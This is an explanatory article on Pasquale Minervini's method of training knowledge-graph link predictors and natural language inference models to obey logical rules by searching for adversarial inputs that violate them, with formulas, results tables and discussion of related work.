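# Pasquale Minervini's work on training neural models to respect logical rules by searching for violations

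## Why check a neural model's answers against logical rules?

Neural networks usually judge one input at a time, so their answers can contradict one another. A model may accept that a cat is a feline and that a feline is an animal, but reject that a cat is an animal. This contradiction shows that at least one of the three answers is wrong, even if the correct answers are unknown.

Pasquale Minervini, whom the University of Edinburgh (2024) lists as a lecturer in natural language processing, built a training method on this observation while at University College London. Someone writes down a logical rule that the model's answers should obey. A search then looks for the inputs on which the model breaks the rule worst, and the model trains on those inputs. *Adversarial Sets for Regularising Neural Link Predictors* (Minervini, Demeester and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to models that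 predict missing facts in databases. *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge* (Minervini and Riedel, 2018) extended it to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another.

### Facts, sentences and rules

A knowledge graph is a store of facts, each a relation between two entities, such as is-a(cat, feline). A link predictor is a model that scores how likely a missing fact is to be true. The link predictors in the 2017 paper first turn each entity into an embedding, a list of numbers that the model usually learns from the data. They then combine the embeddings of the two entities with the numbers that represent the relation to produce a single score.

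Training raises the scores of known facts and lowers the scores of false ones. Knowledge graphs usually contain only true facts, so researchers create false ones by swapping an entity, for example changing is-a(cat, feline) to is-a(cat, teapot). Each true or false fact adds its own term to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The score of is-a(cat, animal) is connected to the scores of the two facts that imply it only through the embeddings they share.

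Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labelling a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely not true, and neutral if it might be true. A model's labels can also be inconsistent with each other in this task. Minervini and Riedel give the example of "The girl plays with a red ball", "The girl plays with a ball" and "The girl plays". If a model predicts that the first sentence entails the second and the second entails the third, but not that the first entails the third, at least one of its three labels is wrong.

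Both examples break the same kind of rule, an if-then statement over a model's outputs:

is-a(X₁, X₂) and is-a(X₂, X₃) ⇒ is-a(X₁, X₃)

The part before the arrow is the body, and the part after it is the head. Each individual statement in the rule is an atom, and the variables can stand for any entities. Whenever the body holds, the head must hold too. This rule expresses transitivity. Another of the five rules in the 2018 paper makes contradiction symmetric, so if one sentence contradicts a second, the second also contradicts the first.

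A model can satisfy such a rule trivially, because an if-then statement is true whenever its body is false. A link predictor that rejected every is-a fact would never break transitivity. The useful measure is therefore the violation rate, which is how often the model rejects the head when it accepts the body. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) reports this rate for a model built on BERT, a pretrained language network, that scored about 90% on a standard NLI test. In about 46% of the sentence triples where the model labelled the first sentence as entailing the second and the second as contradicting the third, it did not label the first and third as contradictory.

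Some newer language models still answer questions accurately but inconsistently. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 questions and four logical rewordings of each. GPT-5.4-mini, without extra reasoning, answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right for only 60.3% of them. Five independent answers at 98.9% accuracy would all be right about 95% of the time, so chance explains little of the drop. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini got all five versions right for 96.9% of the questions. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, found that larger pretrained models satisfied certain logical constraints less often than smaller ones.

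### From altered pictures to clashing answers

The word "adversarial" in both of Minervini's titles comes from work on images. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that an alteration too small to see could change a network's prediction about a picture, and called the altered pictures "adversarial examples". In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy described a way to make them that needs little computation. They worked out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's loss, then shifted every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that would increase it. A network misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits altered this way, and the same kind of network misclassified 17.9% after training on such pictures.

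That procedure relies on the altered picture keeping the original's label, which is safe because a tiny change in brightness does not turn a 3 into a 7. No small change to text is equally safe, since adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Minervini and Riedel give this as a main reason adversarial examples had seen limited use in language processing.

The adversarial examples in Minervini's work are groups of inputs for which the model's answers conflict with each other. The inputs don't have to be slightly altered versions of ones the model gets right. The 2017 paper's term for such a group is an "adversarial set", and it contains one input for each variable in the rule. For transitivity, the set might be cat, feline and animal. Finding a set requires no labels. A conflict means at least one answer is wrong, but it doesn't identify which one, and this matters when training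 has to decide which answer to change.

### Measuring how badly a rule fails

Both papers use an inconsistency loss, which measures the size of a violation, because a yes-or-no check can detect a violation but cannot guide the search for one.

Start with a single atom. Its score is whatever the model outputs: a probability in NLI, or a raw score from a link predictor. If the body has several atoms joined by "and", its score is the lowest score among them. The technical name for this choice is the Gödel t-norm, a t-norm being a function that extends logical "and" from true and false to degrees of truth. Then compare the body with the head:

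inconsistency loss = max(0, body score − head score)

Suppose a model scores is-a(cat, feline) at 0.9, is-a(feline, animal) at 0.8 and is-a(cat, animal) at 0.3. The first two atoms form the rule's body, which takes the lower of their scores, 0.8. The third is the head, so the loss is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The loss would be zero if the head had scored 0.85 or if either body atom had scored 0.2, because the body would then score no higher than the head.

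When a model outputs probabilities, a violation of 0.5 is half the largest possible. The subtraction works just as well on link predictors' raw scores, but those scores need not lie between 0 and 1, so a difference of 0.5 has no fixed meaning.

Taking the minimum has a side effect. Training follows the gradient, which records how much the loss changes when each score moves a little. Lowering the 0.8 reduces the loss, and so does raising the 0.3, but a small change to the 0.9 does nothing. van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, call functions of this kind "single-passing". Other t-norms spread the gradient over both atoms:

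| Reading of "a and b" | Body score for 0.9 and 0.8 | Loss with head at 0.3 | Gradient to the 0.9 atom | Gradient to the 0.8 atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel: min(a, b) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Product: a × b | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Łukasiewicz: max(0, a + b − 1) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |

*Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) chose the product for this reason, and in tests on 20 symbolic problems the product consistently beat the other two. However, the system tested learns rules rather than enforcing them. van Krieken and colleagues consider the Gödel version simple and effective but brittle, because a tiny change in the scores can switch the whole gradient from one atom to the other. The loss of signal is probably mild in a search for transitivity violations. The head involves the first and third entities and both body atoms involve the second, so all three can still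 receive some gradient.

The subtraction in the inconsistency loss corresponds to the Łukasiewicz version of "if A then B", which Li and colleagues' table of t-norms lists as min(1, 1 − a + b). In the cat example, this gives the rule a truth value of 1 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5, which falls short of full truth by 0.5, the same as the inconsistency loss. The Gödel version would give 0.3, a shortfall of 0.7. The two papers therefore combine a Gödel "and" with what amounts to a Łukasiewicz "if-then". Li and colleagues describe Minervini and Riedel's choice simply as the Gödel t-norm and remark that its if-then is discontinuous. With the body at 0.8, the rule's truth value jumps from just under 0.8 to 1 as the head reaches 0.8. That remark does not apply to the loss the two papers minimise, which has no jump.

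A harder problem is deciding which answer to correct when a rule is violated. The gradient pushes the head's score up and the weaker body atom's score down with equal strength. In the cat example, this correctly raises is-a(cat, animal) but wrongly lowers is-a(feline, animal). van Krieken and colleagues discuss the same ambiguity with the rule that all ravens are black. If something appears to be a non-black raven, one can conclude either that it is black after all or that it isn't a raven. They consider changing both judgements at once "somewhat useless". The rule doesn't determine which judgement to change, so the model has to rely on the ordinary loss on known facts, which helps only where the training data bear on the answer in question.

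### Which cases to train on

Adding up the inconsistency loss over every case is impractical because there are too many cases. WN18, a standard test set drawn from the English dictionary database WordNet, has 40,943 entities. Transitivity has three variables, so a single relation gives 40,943³ instances, about 7 × 10¹³. A computer checking a million of them per second would need more than two years for one pass, and the pass would have to be repeated after every training step because the model changes. For sentences, there is no finite list of cases to check.

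Earlier methods dealt with this either by checking fewer cases or by restricting the rules. Rocktäschel, Singh and Riedel (2015), in *Injecting Logical Background Knowledge into Embeddings for Relation Extraction*, checked fewer cases. Their model learned one embedding for each pair of entities and one for each relation, and they scored rules with the product t-norm. For each rule they used every entity pair with at least one relevant known fact, plus an equal number of sampled pairs with none. On relations for which the model saw no facts in training, the rules raised weighted mean average precision (a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1) from 0.03 to 0.38. But each rule in that experiment concerned a single pair of entities at a time, and there were only 41,913 pairs, far fewer than the cases a three-variable rule can have on a large graph.

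Minervini and colleagues make two objections to this approach and to KALE, a related 2016 method by Guo and colleagues. The first is that randomly chosen entities often satisfy the rule already, so the model learns little from them. The word "random" is a little unfair to Rocktäschel and colleagues, who deliberately included the pairs with known facts, but experiments on images support the general point. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on random pixel noise instead of worst-case changes, the networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial pictures, compared with 17.9% after adversarial training. The second objection is that both earlier methods can repair a violation by adjusting the embeddings of the sampled entities, which may do nothing for entities that are rarely sampled.

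Demeester, Rocktäschel and Riedel (2016), in *Lifted Rule Injection for Relation Embeddings*, imposed rules without checking individual cases. In their model, as in the 2015 one, each relation and each entity pair has a vector, and the score of a fact is the dot product of the two (the sum of the products of matching components). Consider the rule that every professor at a place is an employee there. If every component of the "professor at" vector is no larger than the matching component of the "employee at" vector, and no entity pair's vector has a negative component, then "employee at" scores at least as high as "professor at" for every possible pair. One extra loss term per rule encourages this, however many entities there are. Adding rules raised weighted mean average precision from 0.67 to 0.69 on a benchmark drawn from Freebase, a large general knowledge graph. However, the method works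 only for this model and only for simple implications from one relation to another. It can't handle transitivity, which connects three different entity pairs.

Minervini's method keeps the idea of covering all cases but replaces the algebra with a search. The training objective has two sides:

minimise over the model, maximise over the adversarial set: ordinary loss + α × inconsistency loss

The search procedure, or adversary, holds the model fixed and changes the adversarial set to make the inconsistency loss as large as it can. This doesn't affect the ordinary loss, which doesn't depend on that set. Training then holds the set fixed and changes the model to reduce both losses together, and the two steps alternate. The number α sets the weight of the inconsistency loss relative to the ordinary loss; when α is zero, the model trains on the ordinary loss alone. This method is called adversarial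 regularisation, where "regularisation" means adding a term to the loss that steers the model in some way beyond fitting its data. The ordinary loss is still needed because a link predictor that gave every fact the same score would satisfy transitivity but be useless.

The adversary searches for the largest violation because, if that is zero, the rule holds for every input within the adversary's range, including inputs that no sample would have contained. This conclusion is only as reliable as the search, since an adversary that gets stuck on a minor violation can miss a major one. It also applies only within that range, which differs between the two adversaries. The 2017 adversary moves freely through the embedding space and need not land on a real entity, while the 2018 adversary has to produce readable sentences.

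## How was a link predictor trained to obey rules, and what did it gain?

Minervini and colleagues called their 2017 method Adversarial Set Regularisation. Its adversary creates embeddings instead of choosing among real entities, so a search for transitivity violations involves only three embeddings of up to 200 numbers each, however many entities the graph holds. These numbers vary continuously, so the adversary can use gradients to search for violations, which it could not do if it had to switch between real entities.

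### How search and training alternate

The experiments used two link predictors. DistMult represents each relation r by a vector, multiplies it component by component with the embeddings x and y of the two entities, and adds up the results:

DistMult score of r(x, y) = Σᵢ rᵢxᵢyᵢ

Multiplication ignores order, so DistMult always gives r(x, y) and r(y, x) the same score. That suits "married to" but not "parent of". ComplEx avoids the problem by using complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part:

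ComplEx score of r(x, y) = real part of Σᵢ rᵢxᵢȳᵢ

The bar over y flips the sign of its imaginary part, so the order of the entities matters whenever r has a nonzero imaginary part.

Both scores grow if the embeddings grow, and an adversary free to use huge numbers could make a violation as large as it liked. Minervini and colleagues therefore confined all embeddings, real and invented, to one of two regions. In the unit cube every component lies between 0 and 1. On the unit sphere components may be negative, but every embedding has length 1. Training then ran for 100 rounds of these steps:

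1. Start the invented embeddings at those of randomly drawn entities.
2. Move them in the direction that most increases the inconsistency loss, and bring them back into the permitted region by clipping each component (cube) or rescaling the whole vector (sphere). Do this once or ten times.
3. Update the model, once or ten times, on both losses.

In the third step, the inconsistency loss can change only the relation vectors, because the entities it involves are invented and fixed. Training therefore has to correct a violation by changing what a relation such as "is-a" means for every entity, rather than by moving the vector for a single entity such as "cat".

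This is stricter than requiring consistency on the actual graph, since real entities may occupy only a small part of the cube. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert (2018), in *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding?*, motivate the stricter requirement by arguing that a rule should also hold for entities added later, whose embeddings might come from a text description.

### The worst violation by formula

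For some simple rules the adversary does not need to search, because algebra gives the worst case directly. Take the rule "b implies r", for instance that every professor at a place is an employee there. In DistMult the violation for a pair of entities is

score of b(x, y) − score of r(x, y) = Σᵢ (bᵢ − rᵢ)xᵢyᵢ

On the cube, each product xᵢyᵢ can take any value from 0 to 1, whatever the others do. The adversary does best with 1 wherever bᵢ exceeds rᵢ and 0 everywhere else:

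worst violation on the cube = Σᵢ max(0, bᵢ − rᵢ)

On the sphere the products can be negative, but their absolute values add up to at most 1. The adversary does best by putting all of that on the component where b and r differ most, with whichever sign makes the result positive:

worst violation on the sphere = maxᵢ |bᵢ − rᵢ|

Suppose b = (0.4, 0.2, 0.5) and r = (0.9, 0.6, 0.5). The differences b − r are −0.5, −0.4 and 0. The cube formula gives 0, so the rule holds for every pair of embeddings in the cube. The reverse rule, "r implies b", has a worst violation of 0.9, so the model has learned the rule in one direction only. The sphere formula gives 0.5 in both directions. It reaches zero only when the two vectors are identical, which would make every employee a professor as well.

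The 0.5 comes from the pair x = (1, 0, 0) and y = (−1, 0, 0), for which b scores −0.4 and r scores −0.9. The loss compares raw scores, so it counts this as a violation, even though a model that accepts only positive scores would reject both facts and so satisfy the if-then rule.

The cube formula is the same loss that Demeester and colleagues used in 2016 for their more limited model, so their method is a special case of this one. Minervini and colleagues also derived formulas for ComplEx, for symmetry, and for implications that swap the two entities. On the cube, the ComplEx formula for "b implies r" reaches zero only if the real parts of r are at least as large as those of b and the imaginary parts are equal. For example, "parent of" implies "relative of", and "relative of" is symmetric, so its imaginary part should be zero. Fully obeying the rule would then force the imaginary part of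 "parent of" to zero as well, and the model could no longer distinguish parents from children. In practice, the ordinary loss counteracts this, and training produces a compromise between the two.

### Tests on rules absent from the data

To see whether the method could teach a model a rule that the data did not already suggest, Minervini and colleagues generated small artificial graphs with 30 entities, 15 relations and 135 training facts. They picked ten random rules of one type and tested the model on the facts that followed from them, each paired with a false one. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing would score about 50. The figures below are averages over ten repetitions, with embeddings in the unit cube.

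| Rule type | Model | No rules | With search | With formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry: r(X₁, X₂) ⇒ r(X₂, X₁) | DistMult | 96.0 | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| | ComplEx | 45.0 | 90.6 | 91.7 |
| Implication: r(X₁, X₂) ⇒ s(X₁, X₂) | DistMult | 59.2 | 86.3 | 85.0 |
| | ComplEx | 60.8 | 85.8 | 83.6 |
| Swapped implication: r(X₁, X₂) ⇒ s(X₂, X₁) | DistMult | 59.6 | 76.6 | 76.9 |
| | ComplEx | 54.7 | 87.5 | 80.2 |
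| Transitivity: r(X₁, X₂) and r(X₂, X₃) ⇒ r(X₁, X₃) | DistMult | 45.0 | 65.9 | – |
| | ComplEx | 40.9 | 54.8 | – |
| Chain: r(X₁, X₂) and s(X₂, X₃) ⇒ t(X₁, X₃) | DistMult | 41.9 | 44.9 | – |
| | ComplEx | 39.1 | 40.3 | – |

Rules with a single atom in the body worked well, although DistMult gained nothing from the symmetry rule because it is already symmetric. Results for chains of three relations barely improved on the cube. They improved more on the sphere, rising from 39.5 to 49.8 for DistMult, which is still only about as good as guessing.

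The way DistMult computes scores may explain why rules with two body atoms are harder. Suppose a relation's vector has 0.8 in some component, where x and z have 0.5 and y has 1, and all three entities are zero elsewhere. Both body atoms of the transitivity rule then score 0.4 but the head scores 0.2, which violates the rule. A component of −0.8 also allows a violation. If x and z have 1 there and y has 0.5, the body atoms score −0.4 and the head scores −0.8. DistMult can therefore satisfy transitivity over the whole cube only if the relation's vector is all zeros, which gives every fact the same score. The gain from 45.0 to 65.9 must have come from reducing violations without eliminating them. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert prove a similar result for SimplE, a close relative of DistMult: with unrestricted embeddings, it satisfies a chain rule only if the body never holds or the head always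 does.

In the tests reported in the table, the adversary took one gradient step before every ten model updates, so it can't have often come close to the worst violation. The formulas give the exact worst case, but they did no better overall. They were slightly ahead in three of the six comparisons and behind in the other three, once by seven points. Their clear advantage was speed, since runs using them took about a fifth of the time. Minervini and colleagues did not try random embeddings without a search, so it's hard to say how much of the gain comes from looking for bad violations and how much from applying the rule anywhere in the cube.

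### Results on Freebase and WordNet

FB122 is a part of Freebase about people, places and sports, with 9,738 entities, 122 relations and 91,638 training facts. It came with 47 rules, which KALE's creators picked by hand from the candidates that a trained link predictor scored highest. One rule is that a person speaks the official language of the country whose nationality they hold.

For each test fact, the model ranks every entity as a candidate for the missing one. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the right answer's position, so a score of 1.0 means the right answer always came first. Of the test facts, 6,186 follow from the rules and the training facts, and 5,057 do not.

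| Model | All test facts | Deducible facts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 0.628 | 0.874 | 0.313 |
| DistMult with adversarial sets | 0.675 | 0.948 | 0.330 |
| ComplEx | 0.641 | 0.887 | 0.329 |
| ComplEx with adversarial sets | 0.698 | 0.984 | 0.338 |
| TransE | 0.480 | 0.630 | 0.296 |
| KALE, trained on rules | 0.523 | 0.684 | 0.325 |

More than nine-tenths of ComplEx's overall gain came from the deducible facts. On the others, the right answer appeared in the top ten slightly less often than before (45.9% against 46.2%). The model learned little from the rules beyond their consequences. KALE, which builds on the older link predictor TransE, gained more on those other facts. One possible reason is that KALE's rules also adjust the embeddings of real entities, a feature that Minervini and colleagues had counted as a weakness.

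They also report larger relative improvements than KALE achieved over TransE. For ComplEx, this is true of how often the right answer ranked in the top three, five or ten. On overall mean reciprocal rank, however, KALE gained about 9%, the same as ComplEx and more than DistMult's 7.5%. Some of KALE's gain did not come from rules, since a version without them already scored 0.492.

Deducible facts can also be found without a neural network, by a short program that applies the rules to the training facts. The results can then be added to the data. A version of KALE did this before ordinary training and scored 0.713 on the deducible facts, better than the version trained on the rules. Minervini and colleagues' published code has an option for the same procedure, but their paper reports no such result for DistMult or ComplEx. We therefore can't tell whether adversarial training works better than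 simply adding the deduced facts to the data.

On WN18 the rules made no difference. ComplEx scored 0.942 with or without them, and it reached 0.996 on the deducible facts without them. Minervini and colleagues suggested that the model could already learn the rules from the training data. To test this, they kept only a sample of the training facts whose relation appears in the head of a rule. The rules raised ComplEx's score from 0.356 to 0.366 with 20% of those facts, and from 0.538 to 0.540 with 50%. The smaller gain with more data fits their explanation, but both gains are tiny, and the paper doesn't report how much scores varied across repeated runs, so the gains can't be compared with that variation.

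Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, give a better explanation of why there was so little to gain on WN18. In that dataset, 94% of the test facts are training facts in reverse, a problem Toutanova and Chen had noticed in 2015. For example, if the training set contains the fact that feline is a hypernym (a more general term) of cat, the test set may contain the fact that cat is a hyponym (a more specific term) of feline. Dettmers and colleagues wrote a program that only detects such pairs of relations and reverses the facts. It scored 0.963, higher than every neural model they compared it with. On WN18RR, a version they built without the inverse relations, the same program scored 0.35.

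The rules supplied for WN18 include this reversal, from hypernym to hyponym. ComplEx can represent it perfectly by giving the two relations the same real parts and opposite imaginary parts, and nearly every example in the data trains it to do so. The original explanation is therefore correct but incomplete, because WN18 could have shown little benefit from rules even if the method worked very well. FB122 is a better test but still an imperfect one, since it comes from the larger dataset FB15k, for which Dettmers and colleagues report a leakage figure of 81%.

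Minervini also worked on other kinds of background knowledge. In *Regularizing Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Equivalence and Inversion Axioms*, Minervini, Costabello and colleagues (2017) tied together the vectors of relations that mean the same thing or the reverse of each other, which raised TransE's mean reciprocal rank on WordNet by 11%. In *Embedding Cardinality Constraints in Neural Link Predictors*, Muñoz, Minervini and Nickles (2019) penalised models for predicting too many or too few answers. Without this penalty, DistMult gave 24 candidates a probability above 0.8 of being Edgar Allan Poe's parent, including Benjamin Franklin and Poe himself. Ranking measures barely reflect this kind of error, because they depend only on whether Poe's real mother ranks above Franklin.

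### Can an embedding model hold rules at all?

The 2017 results also do not show how often the link predictors broke the rules. Mean reciprocal rank does not measure violations, and Minervini and colleagues published no violation rates from before or after training. Recent studies of other models show that good rankings are a poor guide to whether a model obeys rules.

Delplanque, Genevès and Layaïda (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026) compared three systems on a graph of family relations. They counted how often each system's predictions broke each rule that the data never contradict. CompGCN, a neural network, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.912 and averaged 426 violations per rule. UniKER, which combines embeddings with rules, had a lower mean reciprocal rank of 0.874 but averaged 62.5 violations. The difference varied a lot between rules. Under one rule, if X is the brother of Y and Y is the sister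 of Z, then X is the brother of Z. CompGCN broke this rule in 1,160 of 4,626 cases and UniKER in 35 of 3,158. CompGCN did better than UniKER on a rule about aunts. AnyBURL, which makes predictions from explicit rules, beat both systems on both measures, though family relations suit such a method unusually well.

In *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion*, Mashkova and Hoehndorf (2026) tested DistMult, ComplEx and five other models on ontologies, which are knowledge bases that include general rules as well as facts. A faithful model should score statements that follow from the ontology highest, statements that contradict it lowest, and all others in between. None of the seven models met all the criteria, partly because ordinary training treats every unseen statement as false, whether it is impossible or just undiscovered. Using statements that contradict the ontology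 as false examples, instead of random ones, made the models more faithful but worse at ranking. Minervini's method did not make ranking worse overall on FB122, but neither 2026 study included a model trained with it.

Geometry explains part of the difficulty. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert let each relation have its own threshold for accepting a fact, which is more lenient than comparing raw scores. Even so, with unrestricted embeddings, DistMult and ComplEx can satisfy "b implies r" only if the numbers for b are a multiple of those for r, or if r holds for every pair. Suppose "mother of", "father of" and "guardian of" each imply "responsible for". All three are then scaled copies of the same relation, and at least one must imply another, so the model might have to count every father as a guardian. This result doesn't apply to the unit cube, which excludes negative components. Minervini's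 method therefore relies partly on restricting the embeddings, and the 2017 experiments on real data tuned the choice between cube and sphere like any other setting.

Another approach assigns each relation a region of space and accepts a fact when the combined embeddings of its two entities fall inside that region. "b implies r" then means that b's region lies within r's. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert proved that convex regions (those without dents or holes) can represent a broad class of rules exactly, including transitivity. But their construction uses one dimension per entity, and they showed that some rule sets need almost that many. For WN18, the construction would use about 40,000 dimensions, while Minervini and colleagues used at most 200. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2025) shows a similar requirement for rankings. It finds that a model that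 scores candidates by a dot product needs one dimension fewer than the number of entities to produce every possible ranking, though a particular graph may need far fewer.

Practical region models have to use simpler shapes. BoxE uses boxes, and *Knowledge Graph Embeddings with Representing Relations as Annular Sectors* (2025) notes that it cannot capture chains of relations. Octagons can capture them, and *Capturing Knowledge Graphs and Rules with Octagon Embeddings* (2024) works out which sets of rules octagons can represent. But *Faithful Differentiable Reasoning with Reshuffled Region-based Embeddings* (2024) points out that, outside a restricted class, octagons sometimes can't represent the given rules without also representing others that don't follow from them. Capturing many chain rules together is still difficult, although capturing one is now feasible.

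Other researchers build systems that learn rules directly, without using geometry. GRiD, the system in *Generating Graph-Like Logical Rules for Knowledge Graph Reasoning via Diffusion Models* (2026), produces explicit, human-readable rules, and its predictions are competitive with those of representative embedding models.

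## How did the search for violations work on language inference models, and what did it find?

For language inference, Minervini and Riedel's 2018 adversary searched for violations of five rules among actual sentences instead of inventing embeddings. In these rules, ent(a, b) means that the model labels premise a and hypothesis b as entailment, con and neu stand for contradiction and neutral, and ¬ means "not".

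- **R1:** ent(X₁, X₁). Every sentence entails itself.
- **R2:** con(X₁, X₂) ⇒ con(X₂, X₁). Contradiction is symmetric.
- **R3:** ent(X₁, X₂) ⇒ ¬con(X₂, X₁). If one sentence entails another, the second does not contradict the first.
- **R4:** neu(X₁, X₂) ⇒ ¬con(X₂, X₁). If a pair is neutral, the reversed pair is not a contradiction.
- **R5:** ent(X₁, X₂) and ent(X₂, X₃) ⇒ ent(X₁, X₃). Entailment is transitive.

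Together, R2, R3 and R4 require only that a model label a pair as a contradiction in both orders or in neither. R2 alone is enough to require this, because a model gives each pair exactly one label. A model that breaks R3 labels (a, b) as entailment and (b, a) as contradiction. R2 requires (a, b) to be a contradiction too, so the model also breaks R2. The same argument with "neutral" in place of "entailment" covers R4. Conversely, a model that breaks R2 labels (a, b) as contradiction and (b, a) as entailment or neutral, which breaks R3 or R4.

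### Searching among sentences

An NLI model also represents words as embeddings, so in principle an adversary could shift those numbers along a gradient, as in 2017. The trouble is that a point somewhere between "dog" and "cat" usually corresponds to no word at all. Minervini and Riedel's adversary edits sentences instead and compares the results:

1. Sample some seed sentences, either from the training data or from a language model.
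2. Make variants by changing one word, removing a parse subtree (a phrase that forms a grammatical unit, such as "on a green sled"), or inserting a subtree from another sentence.
3. Use a language model to discard variants that are ungrammatical or implausible.
4. Compute the inconsistency loss of each remaining variant and keep the one with the largest.

This finds the worst violation among the variants it happens to try, which may be far from the worst that exists.

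The third step contains what looks like a misprint. Minervini and Riedel describe keeping sentences with low perplexity, to which the language model assigns high probability. But the printed condition, log p(S) ≤ τ, sets an upper limit on log-probability, which would favour improbable sentences. With the positive τ that the algorithm specifies, it would not filter out any sentences, because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero. They presumably meant an upper limit on perplexity.

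### How often the models broke the rules

Before searching, they counted violations on existing sentence pairs from the training set of SNLI (the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus). Each pair has a photo caption as its premise and a hypothesis written by a crowd worker. They tested three models trained on SNLI. cBiLSTM reads the two sentences in sequence, DAM compares them word by word, and ESIM does some of both. On SNLI's test set, cBiLSTM labelled about 81% of pairs correctly, DAM 86% and ESIM 87%.

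| Violation rate | cBiLSTM | DAM | ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: a sentence entails itself | 23.76% | 0.09% | 1.00% |
| R2: contradiction is symmetric | 46.17% | 16.70% | 9.84% |
| R3: entailment, so no reversed contradiction | 12.29% | 5.92% | 3.23% |
| R4: neutral, so no reversed contradiction | 18.91% | 16.32% | 10.08% |
| Share of all pairs labelled contradictory in one order only | 25.2% | 12.7% | 7.5% |

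The last row follows from the published counts. Each of the 549,367 pairs falls under exactly one of R2, R3 and R4, depending on the label the model gives it in its original order, so the violations of the three rules can be added up.

DAM and ESIM differ by only one percentage point in accuracy, but DAM violated R2 far more often. DAM did better on R1, probably because matching words one by one makes identical sentences easy to recognise. The R2 rate compares a model's prediction for a sentence pair it was trained on with its prediction for the same pair in reverse order, which it was not trained on.

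Minervini and Riedel did not report a violation rate for R5, which needs three linked sentences, or how often the search succeeded. They called the search "especially effective" and printed a selection of the violations it found. The evidence on how common violations are therefore comes from counting them in existing sentence pairs, while the search shows what they can look like.

### What the search turned up

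One search began with "A man in uniform is pushing a medical bed" and "a man is pushing something". DAM's inconsistency loss for R2 on this pair was 0.01. Changing "pushing" to "carrying" in the second sentence raised it to 0.92. DAM then gave contradiction a probability of 0.93 with the edited sentence as the premise, but about 0.01 with the order reversed. Minervini and Riedel took this as a sign that the model lacked common-sense knowledge about how pushing and carrying are related.

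Another find broke R5:

- s₁: "A boy is drinking out of a water fountain shaped like a woman."
- s₂: "A male is getting a drink of water."
- s₃: "A man is getting a drink of water."

DAM labelled s₁ as entailing s₂ with probability 0.96, and s₂ as entailing s₃ with probability 0.93. The body of the rule takes the lower score, 0.93. But DAM gave the pair s₁ and s₃ a label other than entailment with probability 0.97, which leaves at most 0.03 for the head and makes the loss at least 0.90. The paper prints 0.94, slightly more than the body's score allows. The mistake is in the middle step, since a male may be a boy. "Man" is a narrower term than "male", but the model treated the two as interchangeable.

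As in the cat example, training on this violation would lower the score of the mistaken middle step, but it would also wrongly raise the model's probability that a boy at a fountain entails a man getting a drink.

Negation also caused violations, even in the training data. Given one sentence saying that a woman "is rollerskating outside at an event" and another saying that a woman "is not rollerskating", DAM labelled the pair contradictory in only one order. For "Man sitting at a computer" and "The man is not outside running", it predicted entailment in one order and contradiction in the other, each with a probability that rounds to 1. It did the same for a sentence about a woman reading over a coffee and the phrase "martial arts demonstration".

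Minervini and Riedel connected these failures to annotation artefacts, accidental patterns in how the crowd workers wrote. They also noticed that DAM tended to predict entailment between a longer sentence and a shorter one. Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Reverse-engineering NLI*, give a sense of how strong such patterns are. Their main model had an F1 score (a measure combining precision and recall) of 90.7 out of 100 on SNLI, and a version given only the hypothesis still scored about 70. Some clues are easy to spot. Of ten contradictory hypotheses they took from SNLI as examples, two describe the subject of the photo as asleep and one describes her as dead.

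A model that relies on such clues will tend to break R2. Reversing a pair moves a clue such as "asleep" from the hypothesis to the premise, where the model may give it less weight. In one of the printed R2 violations, the search had changed the word "fantastic" to "sleeping".

Some of the generated sentences are odd despite the language-model filter, such as "A dog is hosting an event" and "A person that is holding". One edit turned a middle-aged woman into a middle-aged young woman. Pairs with sentences like these are hard to label correctly, and it is not obvious that the rules should apply to them.

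### When are the rules true?

Minervini and Riedel treated the five rules as basic facts about reasoning. Blanck and colleagues show that some of them depend on what the three labels mean, which the datasets never define exactly. They compare three readings:

| Reading | a entails b | a contradicts b | a and b are neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | a is false or b is true | a is false or b is false | neither of these |
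| Strict | b is true in every possible situation where a is true | b is false in every possible situation where a is true | some possible situation has a with b, and another has a without b |
| Existential import | as strict, and a is possible | as strict, and a is possible | neither of these |

The material reading fails because it makes neutral pairs impossible. If a is false, a both entails and contradicts b. If a is true, it entails b when b is true and contradicts b when b is false.

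The other two readings differ only over impossible premises, such as "a square circle hangs on the wall". On the strict reading, an impossible premise entails everything and contradicts everything, because there is no situation in which to check. The existential-import reading requires the premise to be possible for either label and so calls these pairs neutral. Working through the rules gives the following conditions:

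| Rule | Strict | Existential import |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | always holds | holds if X₁ is possible |
| R2 | always holds | holds if X₂ is possible |
| R3 | holds if X₁ is possible | always holds |
| R4 | always holds | holds if X₁ is possible or X₂ is impossible |
| R5 | always holds | always holds |

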